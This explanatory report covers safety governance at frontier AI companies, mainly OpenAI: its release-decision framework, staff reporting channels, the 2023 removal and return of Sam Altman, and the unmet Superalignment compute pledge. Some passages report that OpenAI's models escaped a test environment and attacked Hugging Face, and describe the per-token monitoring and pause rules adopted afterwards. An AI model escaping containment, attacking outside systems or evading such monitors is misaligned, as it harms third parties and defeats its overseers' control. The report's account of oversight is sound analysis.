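# Safety Culture and Resourcing at Frontier AI Companies, and Public Disclosure by Their Staff

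## How safety work is organised inside AI companies and how staff can raise concerns

Frontier AI companies train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Frontier companies employ people to do safety research, which aims to make AI systems behave as intended, detect when they do not, or limit the harm they can do. The companies have largely decided for themselves how much to spend on this work and when a model is safe enough to release. California and the European Union began to attach legal duties to those decisions only in 2025 and 2026.

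Since 2023, disputes have made parts of this decision-making public. OpenAI's board removed its chief executive, who returned within days. Researchers resigned and published their reasons, employees signed petitions, and in October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff. Most of what outsiders know about these events comes from people who worked at the companies.

Outsiders can learn little about a company's safety work on their own, because the company holds the unreleased models, the test results and the budgets. Companies usually publish a safety framework, a policy on which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do when they find them. Twelve companies had one by May 2025, according to *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025). The paper points out that the people who carry out a framework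 know far more about it than anyone else, including the company's directors, senior managers and most of its employees.

The frameworks give an outside reader little to check. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. The scores rate only the documents, so a company may behave better or worse than its score suggests. But where a company promises only that it "may consider" a pause, nobody can tell from the text whether it has kept that promise.

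It can be hard for outsiders to tell whether a team even exists. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed whether its models posed catastrophic risks. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, first repeated the report and then added that OpenAI denied it. OpenAI said that the team still existed and that the research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. Neither side disputes that senior staff in existing teams are now responsible for subjects such as biology and cyber. Constantin worried that no single team any longer saw all the risks together, but only someone who works at OpenAI could say whether she was right.

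### Who decides

AI companies divide safety work in roughly the same way, though job titles differ. Safety researchers study how models come to deceive or evade control, and how to prevent it. Product safeguard teams handle models that customers already use. OpenAI's team is responsible for writing usage policies, monitoring how people use the models, acting against abuse and passing the lessons to upstream teams (OpenAI, 2025). Evaluators test new models for dangerous abilities. An advisory group above these teams makes recommendations, executives decide, and a board can overrule the executives.

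OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes how the company decides whether to release a model. Staff run automated tests on every model the policy covers and compile a Capabilities Report. The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of leaders from across OpenAI, reads the report and judges whether the model has crossed the "High" or "Critical" threshold in biology and chemistry, in cybersecurity, or in the ability to speed up AI research. A High model would significantly increase an existing risk of severe harm, and a Critical model would create a new kind of threat with no ready precedent. OpenAI defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. For a High model, the group also reads a Safeguards Report, which covers what would stop a malicious user, or the model itself, from causing that harm. The group then recommends release,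 further testing or stronger protection. The chief executive, or someone they designate, makes the decision.

The advisory group has limited power. Company leaders appoint its members for one-year terms and appoint its chair, who has the final say within the group. The leaders can reject the group's advice or decide without it, and OpenAI states that the group has no power to "filibuster". An advantage of the arrangement is that a single identifiable person answers for each release. Any employee may also ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, within limits for very sensitive material, so an executive who overrode the group could expect some colleagues to find out.

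The board's Safety and Security Committee, formed in May 2024, sits at the top of OpenAI's safety structure. OpenAI later made it an independent oversight committee under Zico Kolter, who runs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. The committee reviews company leaders' decisions and can demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision. However, the committee first learns about a new model from a briefing by those same leaders. Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), joined the committee in September 2026. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He asked the world to judge developers by behaviour that outsiders can verify.

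OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written in 2026 to satisfy Californian and European law, keeps these decision rules and refers readers back to them. Other companies tend to disclose less about who has the final say. Stelling and colleagues found that most frameworks do not make clear who can make or veto decisions. Only Anthropic gave any detail about a post resembling a chief risk officer, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit.

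### People, money, compute and authority

Safety work needs staff, money, compute (the computing power used to train, run and study AI models) and influence over release decisions, and a company can supply one while withholding another. Suppose a company hires twenty researchers, and pays them well, to find out whether its largest model conceals its intentions. They need to retrain copies of that model to test their ideas, but the processors are being used for a product launch, so they experiment on a small model and cannot tell whether the results apply to the large one. If they had the processors and found clear signs of deception two days before the release date, the company would still release the model, with their finding in its documentation, unless they could stop the release or persuade someone who could.

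In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the monitoring the company then introduced. Detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every token (a small unit of text) and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. If these find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm.

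Without the authority that last rule grants, the people paged could only watch things go wrong. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power that the monitored models use to run. The company also halted one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold. Researchers can ask for measures like these, but under the Preparedness Framework the chief executive both decides on releases and allocates the resources for carrying out the framework.

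### Safety culture and silence

Procedures work only if people use them when it is inconvenient. Researchers who study hazardous industries use the term "safety culture" for the shared habits that determine whether staff raise concerns, whether managers listen, and whether anyone acts when that could mean missing a deadline or losing revenue. The term spread after the 1986 Chernobyl reactor accident, through an advisory group to the International Atomic Energy Agency. The psychologist James Reason, in *Managing the Risks of Organizational Accidents* (1997), treated a reporting culture as one part of a safety culture. In a reporting culture, people volunteer their own mistakes and near misses, which they will do only if they trust management not to punish them.

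Near misses are important in frontier AI because companies cannot count on learning from accidents. Stelling and colleagues note that older industries improved their practice one accident at a time, but some of the possible harms from AI are irreversible or global. OpenAI has begun to treat incidents as something to learn from. In September 2026, it made six cases public and began rolling out a new internal process for reporting safety issues (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*).

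In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan described how a culture can fail without anybody setting out to be reckless. The space shuttle Challenger broke apart in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. On earlier shuttle flights, hot gas had damaged the rubber seals in the joints of the booster rockets, which the design was never meant to allow. Each time, engineers studied the damage, concluded that enough margin remained, and came to accept that much damage. The evening before Challenger's last launch, engineers at the contractor, Morton Thiokol, advised against flying in the cold. NASA officials challenged them, and Thiokol's managers withdrew the advice. Vaughan used the term "normalization of deviance" for the process by which small departures from a standard, repeated without disaster, come to seem safe and then become the standard.

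AI companies write their own standards, so they can also depart from a standard by revising it. Stelling and colleagues found that some commitments had weakened from one version of a framework to the next. They argue that when a company doesn't give reasons for a change, outsiders cannot easily tell whether it is sensible adaptation or slippage.

OpenAI faced a judgement of this kind in August 2026. If a model has Critical cyber capability, OpenAI's 2025 framework requires it to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. On 7 August OpenAI concluded that its Astra models might have reached that level. It tightened security, accepted what it called "great cost and delays", and left many Astra workloads paused, while some training and testing continued under the new controls. This may well be what the framework requires, but in its public account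 OpenAI did not state whether the Safety Advisory Group had found the new controls good enough for a Critical model. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* went further, arguing that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error stage of training.

People who notice a departure may keep quiet about it, for reasons that Homewood and colleagues collect from research on auditing and other workplaces. Employees fear retaliation from managers or colleagues for speaking up, expect that nothing will change, or want to keep their pay. They also worry about breaching a confidentiality agreement, or about creating a record that a court could later use to show the company knew of a danger. One experiment the paper cites found that groups behave less honestly when their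 members share a reward, as everyone who owns stock does when a model launch succeeds. Little of this evidence comes from AI companies, but all the incentives it describes are present there. The paper proposes remedies including credibly anonymous surveys and interviews, protection for whistleblowers, and a plain explanation of what a confidentiality agreement does and does not forbid.

### Routes for raising a concern

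An employee's risk in raising concerns depends heavily on the terms of the job. Most staff at American technology companies work at will, so the employer can dismiss them at any time for almost any reason. Much of their pay is equity earned over several years, and they normally forfeit any unearned portion when they leave. Their confidentiality duties continue after the job ends. A foreign employee on an H-1B visa, a common American permit for skilled workers, generally has up to 60 days after the job ends to find another sponsor, change immigration status or leave the country.

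Raising a concern with a manager carries the least risk for an employee. The manager can order a test rerun or refer the question to senior staff the same day, and most technical concerns need nothing more. But the manager also writes the employee's performance review and may be responsible for the deadline that the concern threatens.

An internal channel lets staff bypass that manager. OpenAI (2024) directed staff to the employee relations team, the legal team or an Integrity Line, which opened in April 2024 and takes anonymous reports at any hour. In a small team, however, the substance of a complaint can reveal who made it. A later version of OpenAI's policy handles AI safety concerns separately from misconduct, which is a real improvement because a dangerous decision may break no rule. Drew reported in *OpenAI One-Ups Anthropic with New Whistleblower Policy* that the company's update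 followed similar steps by Anthropic.

Critics doubt that such channels protect the people who use them. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* objected that OpenAI's channels ran through the legal team, which would also have to defend the company. AIWI, a group that supports whistleblowers in AI, warns that an internal policy usually creates no right an employee can enforce in court. It also cites research in which internal reporters account for over 90% of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws. This suggests that keeping a complaint inside the company doesn't guarantee safety. But it is weak evidence that internal reporting is riskier than other routes, because if most people complain internally first, they will make up most of the cases even when every route is equally risky.

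An employee who writes to the board reaches people who can overrule the chief executive and demand documents the employee cannot see. But this bypasses all the executives who control the employee's job, and directors may ask those same executives for an explanation. The three researchers OpenAI dismissed in October 2026 addressed a joint letter to the board's safety committee and the Safety Advisory Group, but only after their dismissal.

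A regulator can investigate and impose penalties. OpenAI's policy recognises that staff have a right to report to bodies including the Securities and Exchange Commission and the California Attorney General. These agencies act on breaches of law, and many bad decisions about risk are legal. The gap has narrowed in California, where a company now faces fines of up to $1 million for violating its own published framework, although Stelling and colleagues note that the law does not make clear what counts as a violation. Investigations are slow, and the law protects only some reports.

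An outside assessor, such as the research organisation METR, can understand technical concerns that most regulators would not. Homewood and colleagues cite evidence that employees sometimes tell reviewers about problems they have kept from senior management. But the company decides what an invited assessor may see, and an employee who discloses too much may breach a duty of confidentiality. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, the dismissed researchers Korbak, Wang and Balesni maintain that their dealings with outside organisations stayed within their jobs. They ask OpenAI to set out how staff may work with such organisations, so that staff know what is allowed.

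Going to the press can put a matter before the public and lawmakers within a day. But the source can lose their job and be sued, often with less legal protection than if they had reported to an agency. They have no control over what follows, and it may harm their coworkers. Korbak and colleagues deny leaking a story about new AI designs that would be harder to monitor, and write that the article damaged their attempt to negotiate limits on such designs between companies.

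Someone who resigns publicly puts their name to the concern and gives up a salary, unvested equity and sometimes a visa, which is a large part of why people believe them. They can then speak more freely, within any confidentiality and non-disparagement terms (promises not to criticise the company) that still bind them. But they lose access to the models and test results, and their knowledge of the company becomes more out of date with every new model.

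## The removal and return of Sam Altman at OpenAI, November 2023

In the autumn of 2023, OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and its chief technology officer, Mira Murati, took complaints about the chief executive, Sam Altman, to the board. Sutskever was also a co-founder and a director. The board dismissed Altman on 17 November. Five days later he was back, and three of the four directors who had removed him were giving up their seats. The case is an unusually full test of raising concerns internally, because the complaints reached people who had the legal power to act on them and used it.

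### Why the board could dismiss him

OpenAI's founders set it up as a charity in 2015 to ensure that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI as capable as people across most kinds of work, benefits all of humanity. In 2019 OpenAI added a for-profit company to raise capital, but capped investors' returns and left the nonprofit in control. Microsoft eventually invested $13 billion, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board* (2024), but it had no vote on who ran the company. When it announced Altman's dismissal, OpenAI (2023) noted that most directors were independent and that the independent directors held no equity.

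A nonprofit's directors must serve its mission. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, told a jury in 2026 that a nonprofit board doesn't manage the organisation but chooses and evaluates the chief executive, and may properly dismiss one who is not advancing the mission (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). Schizer was a paid witness for one side, but this part of his testimony is ordinary nonprofit law.

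OpenAI's bylaws let a majority of directors remove any other director by written consent, without warning or a formal meeting. The board had nine members at the start of 2023, and three left during the year. The remaining six were Altman, Sutskever, Greg Brockman (the company's president and the board's chair), and three independent directors: Adam D'Angelo, who ran the website Quora; Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur. Sutskever and the three independent directors now made a majority, though they would have needed a fifth vote on the nine-member board.

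The directors still depended on Altman for most of what they knew about the company. McCauley testified that OpenAI's structure could resist pressure from investors only if the company's leaders kept the board informed.

### What Sutskever and Murati reported

Sutskever gave his account under oath in October 2025, in testimony published as the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*. After he talked to the independent directors about Altman, they asked him for supporting screenshots, and he wrote a 52-page memo. In it he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", of undermining his executives and of setting them against one another. Sutskever thought the board should dismiss Altman. He sent the memo only to the three independent directors, using a form of disappearing email, because he believed that if Altman learned of the discussions, he would "find a way to make them disappear".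 In a second memo, Sutskever criticised Brockman.

Most of the complaints discussed in the deposition concern management and are not specific to an AI company. Sutskever wrote that Altman had told him and Jakub Pachocki, another senior researcher, conflicting things about how the company would be run. In one section of the memo, he accused Altman of subtle retaliation after Murati gave Altman critical feedback. In another, he faulted Altman for neither accepting nor rejecting the demands of Dario Amodei, who later left to co-found Anthropic.

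One complaint in the memo concerned the Deployment Safety Board, an internal OpenAI panel that reviewed new models before release. The memo alleged that Altman had misled Murati about whether Jason Kwon, a senior legal executive, thought GPT-4 Turbo needed to go through the panel. According to *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026), Murati later testified that Altman told her the legal team had cleared a model to bypass the panel, and that she did not believe he was telling the truth.

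Sutskever's knowledge of this episode was secondhand. He got the screenshots from Murati, never asked Kwon, and testified that he did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the review. The allegation therefore rests mainly on Murati and concerns what Altman told a colleague, and nobody has shown that the model was dangerous.

The independent directors also had concerns. Toner said in May 2024 that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the few formal safety processes OpenAI had, and withheld information about the release of ChatGPT and his ownership of the company's startup fund. Shivon Zilis, who left the board in 2023, supported Toner's account of the ChatGPT release, testifying that the board had "voiced extreme concern" that it happened without any communication to them, according to The Standard's *In OpenAI trial former technology chief says Altman sowed chaos*.

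The complaints are therefore hard to sort into "safety" and "candour". If a chief executive gives a false account of a safety review, the board cannot tell whether the review took place, even if the model turns out to be harmless. But this argument depends on the directors having good evidence that the account was false, and they had checked little of what they were given.

The board announced publicly that, after a "deliberative review process", it had concluded that Altman was "not consistently candid in his communications with the board". The announcement gave no example and did not mention any safety process. OpenAI's staff, most of whom had never seen the memo, had to decide whom to believe based on a few sentences.

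### Five days

Altman learned of his dismissal on a video call a few minutes before it took effect. The board made Murati interim chief executive and removed Brockman as chairman. Brockman resigned that day, and Pachocki and two other researchers then resigned too. McCauley later testified that she and other directors heard reports that Altman and Brockman were phoning employees to tell them there had been "an evil coup".

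Sutskever had not expected the staff to "feel strongly either way". In a meeting with the directors, the executive team warned that OpenAI would be destroyed unless Altman returned, and that its destruction would be inconsistent with the mission. By Sutskever's account, Toner answered that it would be consistent with the mission. That is a defensible reading of the charity's purpose, since the charity existed to benefit humanity and the company was only a means. Sutskever testified that he could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right, but that this was not such a case.

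That weekend the directors also discussed merging with Anthropic, whose leaders would have taken over OpenAI. Sutskever recalled that he was very unhappy about the idea, that Toner was the most supportive of the directors, and that the talks ended quickly because Anthropic raised practical obstacles. He did not know which side had approached the other first.

The investors Microsoft, Thrive Capital, Tiger Global and Sequoia reportedly pressed for Altman's return, though none could outvote the board. On Sunday 19 November, Altman and Brockman came to OpenAI's offices to negotiate, with Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, mediating. The board refused to reinstate Altman and appointed Emmett Shear, who had run the streaming service Twitch, as interim chief executive. Microsoft then announced that it would hire Altman, Brockman and several colleagues to run a new AI research team.

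By the next day, 745 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to resign unless the board stepped down. Such a threat is ordinarily hard to carry out, but these employees could go to Microsoft, whose leaders Altman later thanked in a message to staff for having been "ready to welcome all of us". If the board had held out, it might have kept control of the charity but lost all its researchers to Microsoft.

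The staff also had money at stake. Thrive Capital was about to lead a purchase of employees' shares at a valuation of $86 billion, and Altman's removal put the sale in doubt. It went ahead after he returned. The sale could have swayed people who held equity worth far more than their salaries, but there is no good evidence of how many signed for that reason. Others may have signed out of loyalty to Altman or anger at the board's silence. Toner later said that many employees feared retaliation if they did not support him.

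Sutskever also signed the letter. According to CBS News' *OpenAI chief Sam Altman takes stand in court bout with Elon Musk* (2026), he testified that he did so to try to keep the company from being destroyed. In his deposition, he denied having worried about his equity that weekend. Murati had supplied most of the evidence against Altman, but she pressed the directors for a fuller justification and wanted him to remain chief executive. She testified that OpenAI was at "catastrophic risk of falling apart".

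On 21 November the directors agreed to rehire Altman. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board. D'Angelo stayed, Bret Taylor, a former Salesforce executive, joined as chair, and the economist Larry Summers joined as a director. Altman and Brockman did not get their board seats back, and Altman accepted an investigation into the events. Altman and Taylor told staff in *Sam Altman returns as CEO, OpenAI has a new initial board* that Microsoft had gained a non-voting observer. Rosie Campbell, who then worked on safety at OpenAI, testified that she worried the new directors lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as those they replaced.

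### The outside lawyers' review

Taylor and Summers hired the law firm WilmerHale in December 2023. Its lawyers read more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people, including the former directors. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of a few paragraphs, declared its full confidence in Altman and Brockman, and returned Altman to the board. It also appointed three more directors and announced an anonymous whistleblower hotline.

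According to the summary, WilmerHale found that a breakdown of trust led to the dismissal, and that the board's decision "did not arise out of concerns regarding product safety or security" or the pace of development. This finding is compatible with the complaint about the Deployment Safety Board if the directors cared mainly about whether Altman had told the truth. WilmerHale also found that the board's public statement accurately described its reasons, and that the board acted in haste, without a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond. Taylor told reporters that the earlier board had acted in good faith, according to OODAloop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024).

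WilmerHale's best-known conclusion was that the board had acted within its "broad discretion" but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". The latter is an easy standard for Altman to meet, because a board may reasonably dismiss a chief executive it no longer trusts even when nothing compels it to. The summary left out whether Altman had misled the directors or his colleagues, which was what outsiders most needed to know.

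The review produced no written report, as Tech Brew noted in its summary of an April 2026 New Yorker investigation. Altman has said that the new directors received oral briefings, but a person involved disputes his account. The two men who oversaw the review had joined the board as part of the deal that restored Altman, so they had an obvious interest in that deal holding. Sutskever testified that he had no reason to doubt their independence but was too far removed from the review to judge its integrity. The lack of a written report makes it hard for anyone else to judge the review's integrity.

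### Musk v. Altman

Much of the evidence above became public only because Elon Musk sued. Musk co-founded OpenAI, left its board in 2018 and now owns a competitor, xAI. His lawsuit, filed in 2024, accused Altman and Brockman of abandoning OpenAI's charitable purpose to enrich insiders. The people involved in the November crisis testified under oath at the trial in Oakland, California, in the spring of 2026.

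Toner testified that the dismissal had "no single cause" and followed a pattern that included concerns about Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight. McCauley described dishonesty that others at the company had begun to copy. Murati said that Altman told one person one thing and another person "completely the opposite". Altman rejected this description and told the court that he was "an honest and trustworthy businessperson".

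Several witnesses had interests of their own. Murati runs another AI company, and Zilis works for Musk and is the mother of four of his children. Sutskever, by contrast, had financial reasons to favor OpenAI. He still owned a stake in the company, which had grown in value since he left in 2024, and he thought OpenAI was probably paying his lawyers. That makes his criticism of Altman more credible, although the parts he heard from Murati are still secondhand.

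On 18 May 2026, the jury deliberated for less than two hours and found unanimously that Musk had sued too late (Michigan Public, 2026). He had three years to bring a claim for breach of charitable trust. OpenAI argued that this period had begun long before, since his direct donations ended in 2017 and the for-profit company was created in 2019. Musk replied that the breach was not complete, or that he had not known of it, until Microsoft's 2023 investment removed the caps on profit, according to the Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission*. The jury's finding was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it and dismissed the claims. Musk said he would appeal.

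The jurors therefore never had to decide whether Altman had lied to his board or whether OpenAI had neglected safety. Outsiders would have learned little more about safety from a verdict on the merits, because the claims were about a charity's purpose and its money, and the judge had ruled that the existential risk from AI was outside the scope of the trial. OpenAI won the case, but the court neither cleared Altman of the witnesses' allegations nor confirmed them.

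### Did money defeat oversight, or did the board act badly?

Some people see the five days as proof that a nonprofit board cannot control a company worth tens of billions of dollars. The directors had the votes and the legal authority, and WilmerHale agreed that they had acted within their discretion. They lost because the staff, the investors and Microsoft could together take away everything the board was supposed to govern. According to California Insider's *Altman testifies in OpenAI trial, fires back at accusations of cofounder Musk*, Altman said on a podcast that the board had the legal ability to fire him but that "in practice it didn't quite work", and he called this a governance failure. At the trial he added that the outgoing board had rehired him and appointed its successors. That is formally correct, but the board did so while nearly the whole staff was threatening to leave.

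Others think the board deserved to lose. It acted on a memo drawn largely from one executive's screenshots. In the memo, Sutskever suggested that the directors talk to several named colleagues, but he recalled no discussion of doing so. When asked why he had not spoken to those people himself, he said it had not occurred to him. He called the process rushed and blamed the directors' inexperience. Toner had a personal conflict with Altman. In October 2023 she had published an article that criticised OpenAI and, as Sutskever remembered it, praised Anthropic. Sutskever had discussed with Altman whether she should leave the board. Employees who knew even some of this had reason to object to losing their chief executive, and perhaps their company, without an explanation.

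I'd be wary of choosing between these readings, since the board could have been careless and still have been right about Altman.

The board's worst mistakes came partly from the problem it was trying to solve. A proper inquiry would have required questioning Altman's colleagues and hearing his response, but Sutskever expected Altman to shut the discussions down as soon as he learned of them. The directors could at least have published their evidence after dismissing him. That might have won over some staff, but Murati had already seen most of it and still wanted Altman to stay.

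## OpenAI's promise of a fifth of its computing power for safety research

OpenAI promised a fifth of its computing power to a team called Superalignment, which was to find ways to control a superintelligence, a hypothetical AI system far more capable than any human. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, the company's head of alignment, took charge of the team four months before Sutskever voted to dismiss Altman. Ten months after the promise, both men had left and OpenAI had closed the team. People familiar with the team's work said it had never received anything close to a fifth of the company's computing power.

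### The wording of the pledge

OpenAI made the promise in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), which Leike and Sutskever wrote. The company said that over four years it would devote "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to aligning superintelligence, a problem it aimed to solve in the same period. Leike said on Twitter that 20% was "not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023).

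The research plan required a large supply of graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that train and run AI models. The team wanted to build an automated alignment researcher, roughly as good as a human one, and run it at enormous scale to align more powerful systems. Before anyone could trust it, the team would have to test its methods, partly by deliberately training misaligned models and checking whether the methods caught them.

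The words "secured to date" limit the pledge to a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so chips it bought later didn't increase what it had promised. "Secured" could mean only the chips already running, or it could also include capacity that suppliers had agreed to deliver later. OpenAI didn't say which, and it didn't publish the amount.

OpenAI promised the computing power over four years, ending in July 2027, but gave no schedule, so the team had to guess at one. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites a person familiar with the team's work who said that nobody ever explained how to calculate the 20%. It might have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% a year for three years and most of the total in the fourth.

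The post is clearer about what the compute was for. Leike and Sutskever called the new Superalignment team OpenAI's "chief basic research bet", but they expected "many teams to contribute", so OpenAI never strictly promised the whole fifth to Superalignment. They also said the team's work was in addition to OpenAI's existing efforts to make products like ChatGPT safer, from which a reader in 2023 could reasonably conclude that ordinary product safety would not count towards the 20%.

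### What a fixed amount is worth in a growing company

Suppose that in July 2023 OpenAI had secured enough chips to do 100 units of computing a year, and that its capacity then tripled every year. These numbers are invented, but they show how much the schedule affects the amount of computing alignment research gets. Each cell below gives the units that go to alignment research and, in brackets, their share of the company's computing that year.

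| Year of the pledge | Company total | 20 units every year | 20 units in all, spread evenly | 20 units in all, mostly at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100 | 20 (20%) | 5 (5%) | 1 (1%) |
| Second | 300 | 20 (6.7%) | 5 (1.7%) | 1 (0.3%) |
| Third | 900 | 20 (2.2%) | 5 (0.6%) | 1 (0.1%) |
| Fourth | 2,700 | 20 (0.7%) | 5 (0.2%) | 17 (0.6%) |
| All four | 4,000 | 80 (2%) | 20 (0.5%) | 20 (0.5%) |

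On the most generous schedule, alignment research gets a fifth of OpenAI's computing power in the first year and 2% of the total over the four years. If the promise meant a fifth of all the computing power OpenAI would use in those four years, alignment research would get 800 units, which is ten times what the most generous schedule provides and forty times what the other two provide.

A fixed amount can still be a serious promise, because 20 units of computing will run the same experiments in 2027 as in 2023. However, the team wanted to study the most capable models, and experiments on those need more computing as the models grow. Meanwhile, the same 20 units become a smaller share of the company's growing capacity. In the example, OpenAI could deliver all 20 units in the final year and use less than 1% of that year's capacity. Delivering them at the start, when the team was asking for them,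 would have taken a much larger share. Waiting until the fourth year would also make little sense for a project that was supposed to finish by then.

### What the team received

About half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Kahn that Superalignment got its compute through OpenAI's ordinary budget, which the company reassessed every quarter, and that its share was far below 20%. Between budget meetings, researchers could ask for extra "flex" capacity for new projects. The sources said OpenAI's leaders routinely turned down Superalignment's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, conveyed the refusals, and others, including Mira Murati, took part in the decisions.

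In December 2023 the team published experiments in which a weaker AI model supervised a stronger one. But one source told Kahn that the shortage of compute held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

All of Kahn's sources were anonymous. They said they feared losing their jobs, their vested equity or both. People from one disappointed team may also share a one-sided view of how a company should divide its chips. But they named the executives involved and described the budgeting process, and OpenAI could easily have corrected any errors in their account. OpenAI, McGrew and Murati did not respond to Kahn's requests for comment.

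Superalignment kept asking for more computing power while its total stayed far below a fifth of what OpenAI had secured by July 2023. This rules out the innocent explanation that the team was too new or too small to use what OpenAI had set aside for it. Refusals alone would prove little, since teams across an AI company compete for GPUs and Kahn does not report how often product teams were refused.

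Five sources said the trouble worsened after the board crisis of November 2023, and one said it had existed from the start, which could both be true. Sutskever never returned to work after the crisis, and the sources said he was the only person on the team with enough influence to win arguments over compute. If they were right, the team's resources depended more on one co-founder's influence than on the company's public promise.

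In April 2026 the New Yorker reported that the team got only about 1% to 2% of OpenAI's computing power, on the oldest hardware, according to Tech Brew. The investigation drew on Sutskever's memos and on more than 200 pages of notes by Dario Amodei. Tech Brew does not say who supplied the figure, but it cannot have come from Amodei's notes, because he left OpenAI well before the pledge. Tech Brew's summary does not include a reply from OpenAI about the compute. It quotes a company representative who, when the magazine asked to interview researchers working on existential safety, answered, "That's not, like, a thing."

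The figure is consistent with what Kahn's sources said, although the same people may have spoken to both publications. Older chips do less work per hour, so if the New Yorker's percentage counts chips, the team's share of the actual computing was even smaller.

Even so, a share of 1% to 2% doesn't prove that OpenAI broke the literal terms of its promise. It is far below the first-year share in two of the schedules above, but it fits the one that leaves almost everything to the fourth year. OpenAI could still be planning to deliver the rest by July 2027. But if so, it would have had good reason to tell the team, and Kahn's source said it never did.

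### Leike's resignation

OpenAI announced Sutskever's departure in mid-May 2024, and Leike resigned the same week. On 17 May, Leike gave his reasons in a series of posts on X. He wrote that at OpenAI "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He said that for months his team had been "sailing against the wind" and sometimes "struggling for compute", which made its research increasingly hard. Goldman (2024) reported that he ended by telling OpenAI's employees that they could "ship" the cultural change the company needed and that he was counting on them.

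Leike was in a better position than almost anyone to judge, because he had helped write the pledge and had led the team it was supposed to benefit. He also had an interest in the argument, as would any manager whose requests had failed, and later that month he joined Anthropic, a competitor. His posts gave no figures, so outsiders could not check how short of compute the team had been. But his complaint, made under his own name, matches what Kahn's anonymous sources described.

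Altman and Greg Brockman replied on X, thanking Leike and agreeing that safety work had to keep growing to match the stakes of each new model. They also said that OpenAI would put more weight on testing the models it was developing and less on theories about how to make future models safe, and that "empirical understanding can help inform the way forward." That is a reasonable position on research strategy, and many alignment researchers share it, but it does not answer Leike, whose team needed the chips for experiments. In the passages Kahn quotes, they did not mention compute or the 20%.

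OpenAI told the team's remaining members, about 25 people, that it was disbanding the group and would reassign them within the company.

### How OpenAI restated the promise

The Office of Senator Brian Schatz (2024) published a letter of 22 July in which five senators asked Altman whether OpenAI would honour its commitment to give "20 percent of its computing resources" to research on AI safety. They also asked what steps it was taking to do so or, if it would not, what the actual percentage was.

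The senators had left out "secured to date", so they were asking about a larger promise than the one OpenAI had made. They had also asked OpenAI to give a number only if its answer was no. Jason Kwon, by then OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied by letter on 31 July that the company would keep its promise to give safety research 20% of its computing resources over multiple years, as BNN Bloomberg (2024) reported. He specified that this meant 20% of the resources OpenAI had already secured when it made the pledge. He also maintained that OpenAI had always intended the commitment for safety efforts across the company, not a single team.

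The next day Altman posted that "as we said last july", OpenAI was committed to allocating at least 20% of its computing resources "to safety efforts across the entire company", according to NDTV.

OpenAI's point about the teams was fair, since its 2023 post said it expected several to contribute. But the company had promised the compute for aligning superintelligence. "Safety efforts" covers far more, including filters that stop a chatbot from giving dangerous advice, so the promise became easier to keep. Altman also left out the original limit to compute secured by July 2023, which made the promise sound bigger.

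The wider purpose could make the promise much easier to keep. The monitoring that OpenAI introduced in 2026, after its models attacked Hugging Face, adds roughly 20% to the compute needed to run the monitored models. This is useful safety work, but if OpenAI counts it, the company could meet much of the 2024 version of the promise without running any experiments on how to align a superintelligence.

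### The teams that came and went

Staff kept leaving after Superalignment closed. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had quit in April 2024, told Fortune (2024) in August that the number of staff working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI) had fallen from about 30 to 16. Those who had left included the co-founder John Schulman and several alignment researchers. Kokotajlo was estimating from outside the company, and his figure covers only AGI safety work, but the named departures make a large fall believable.

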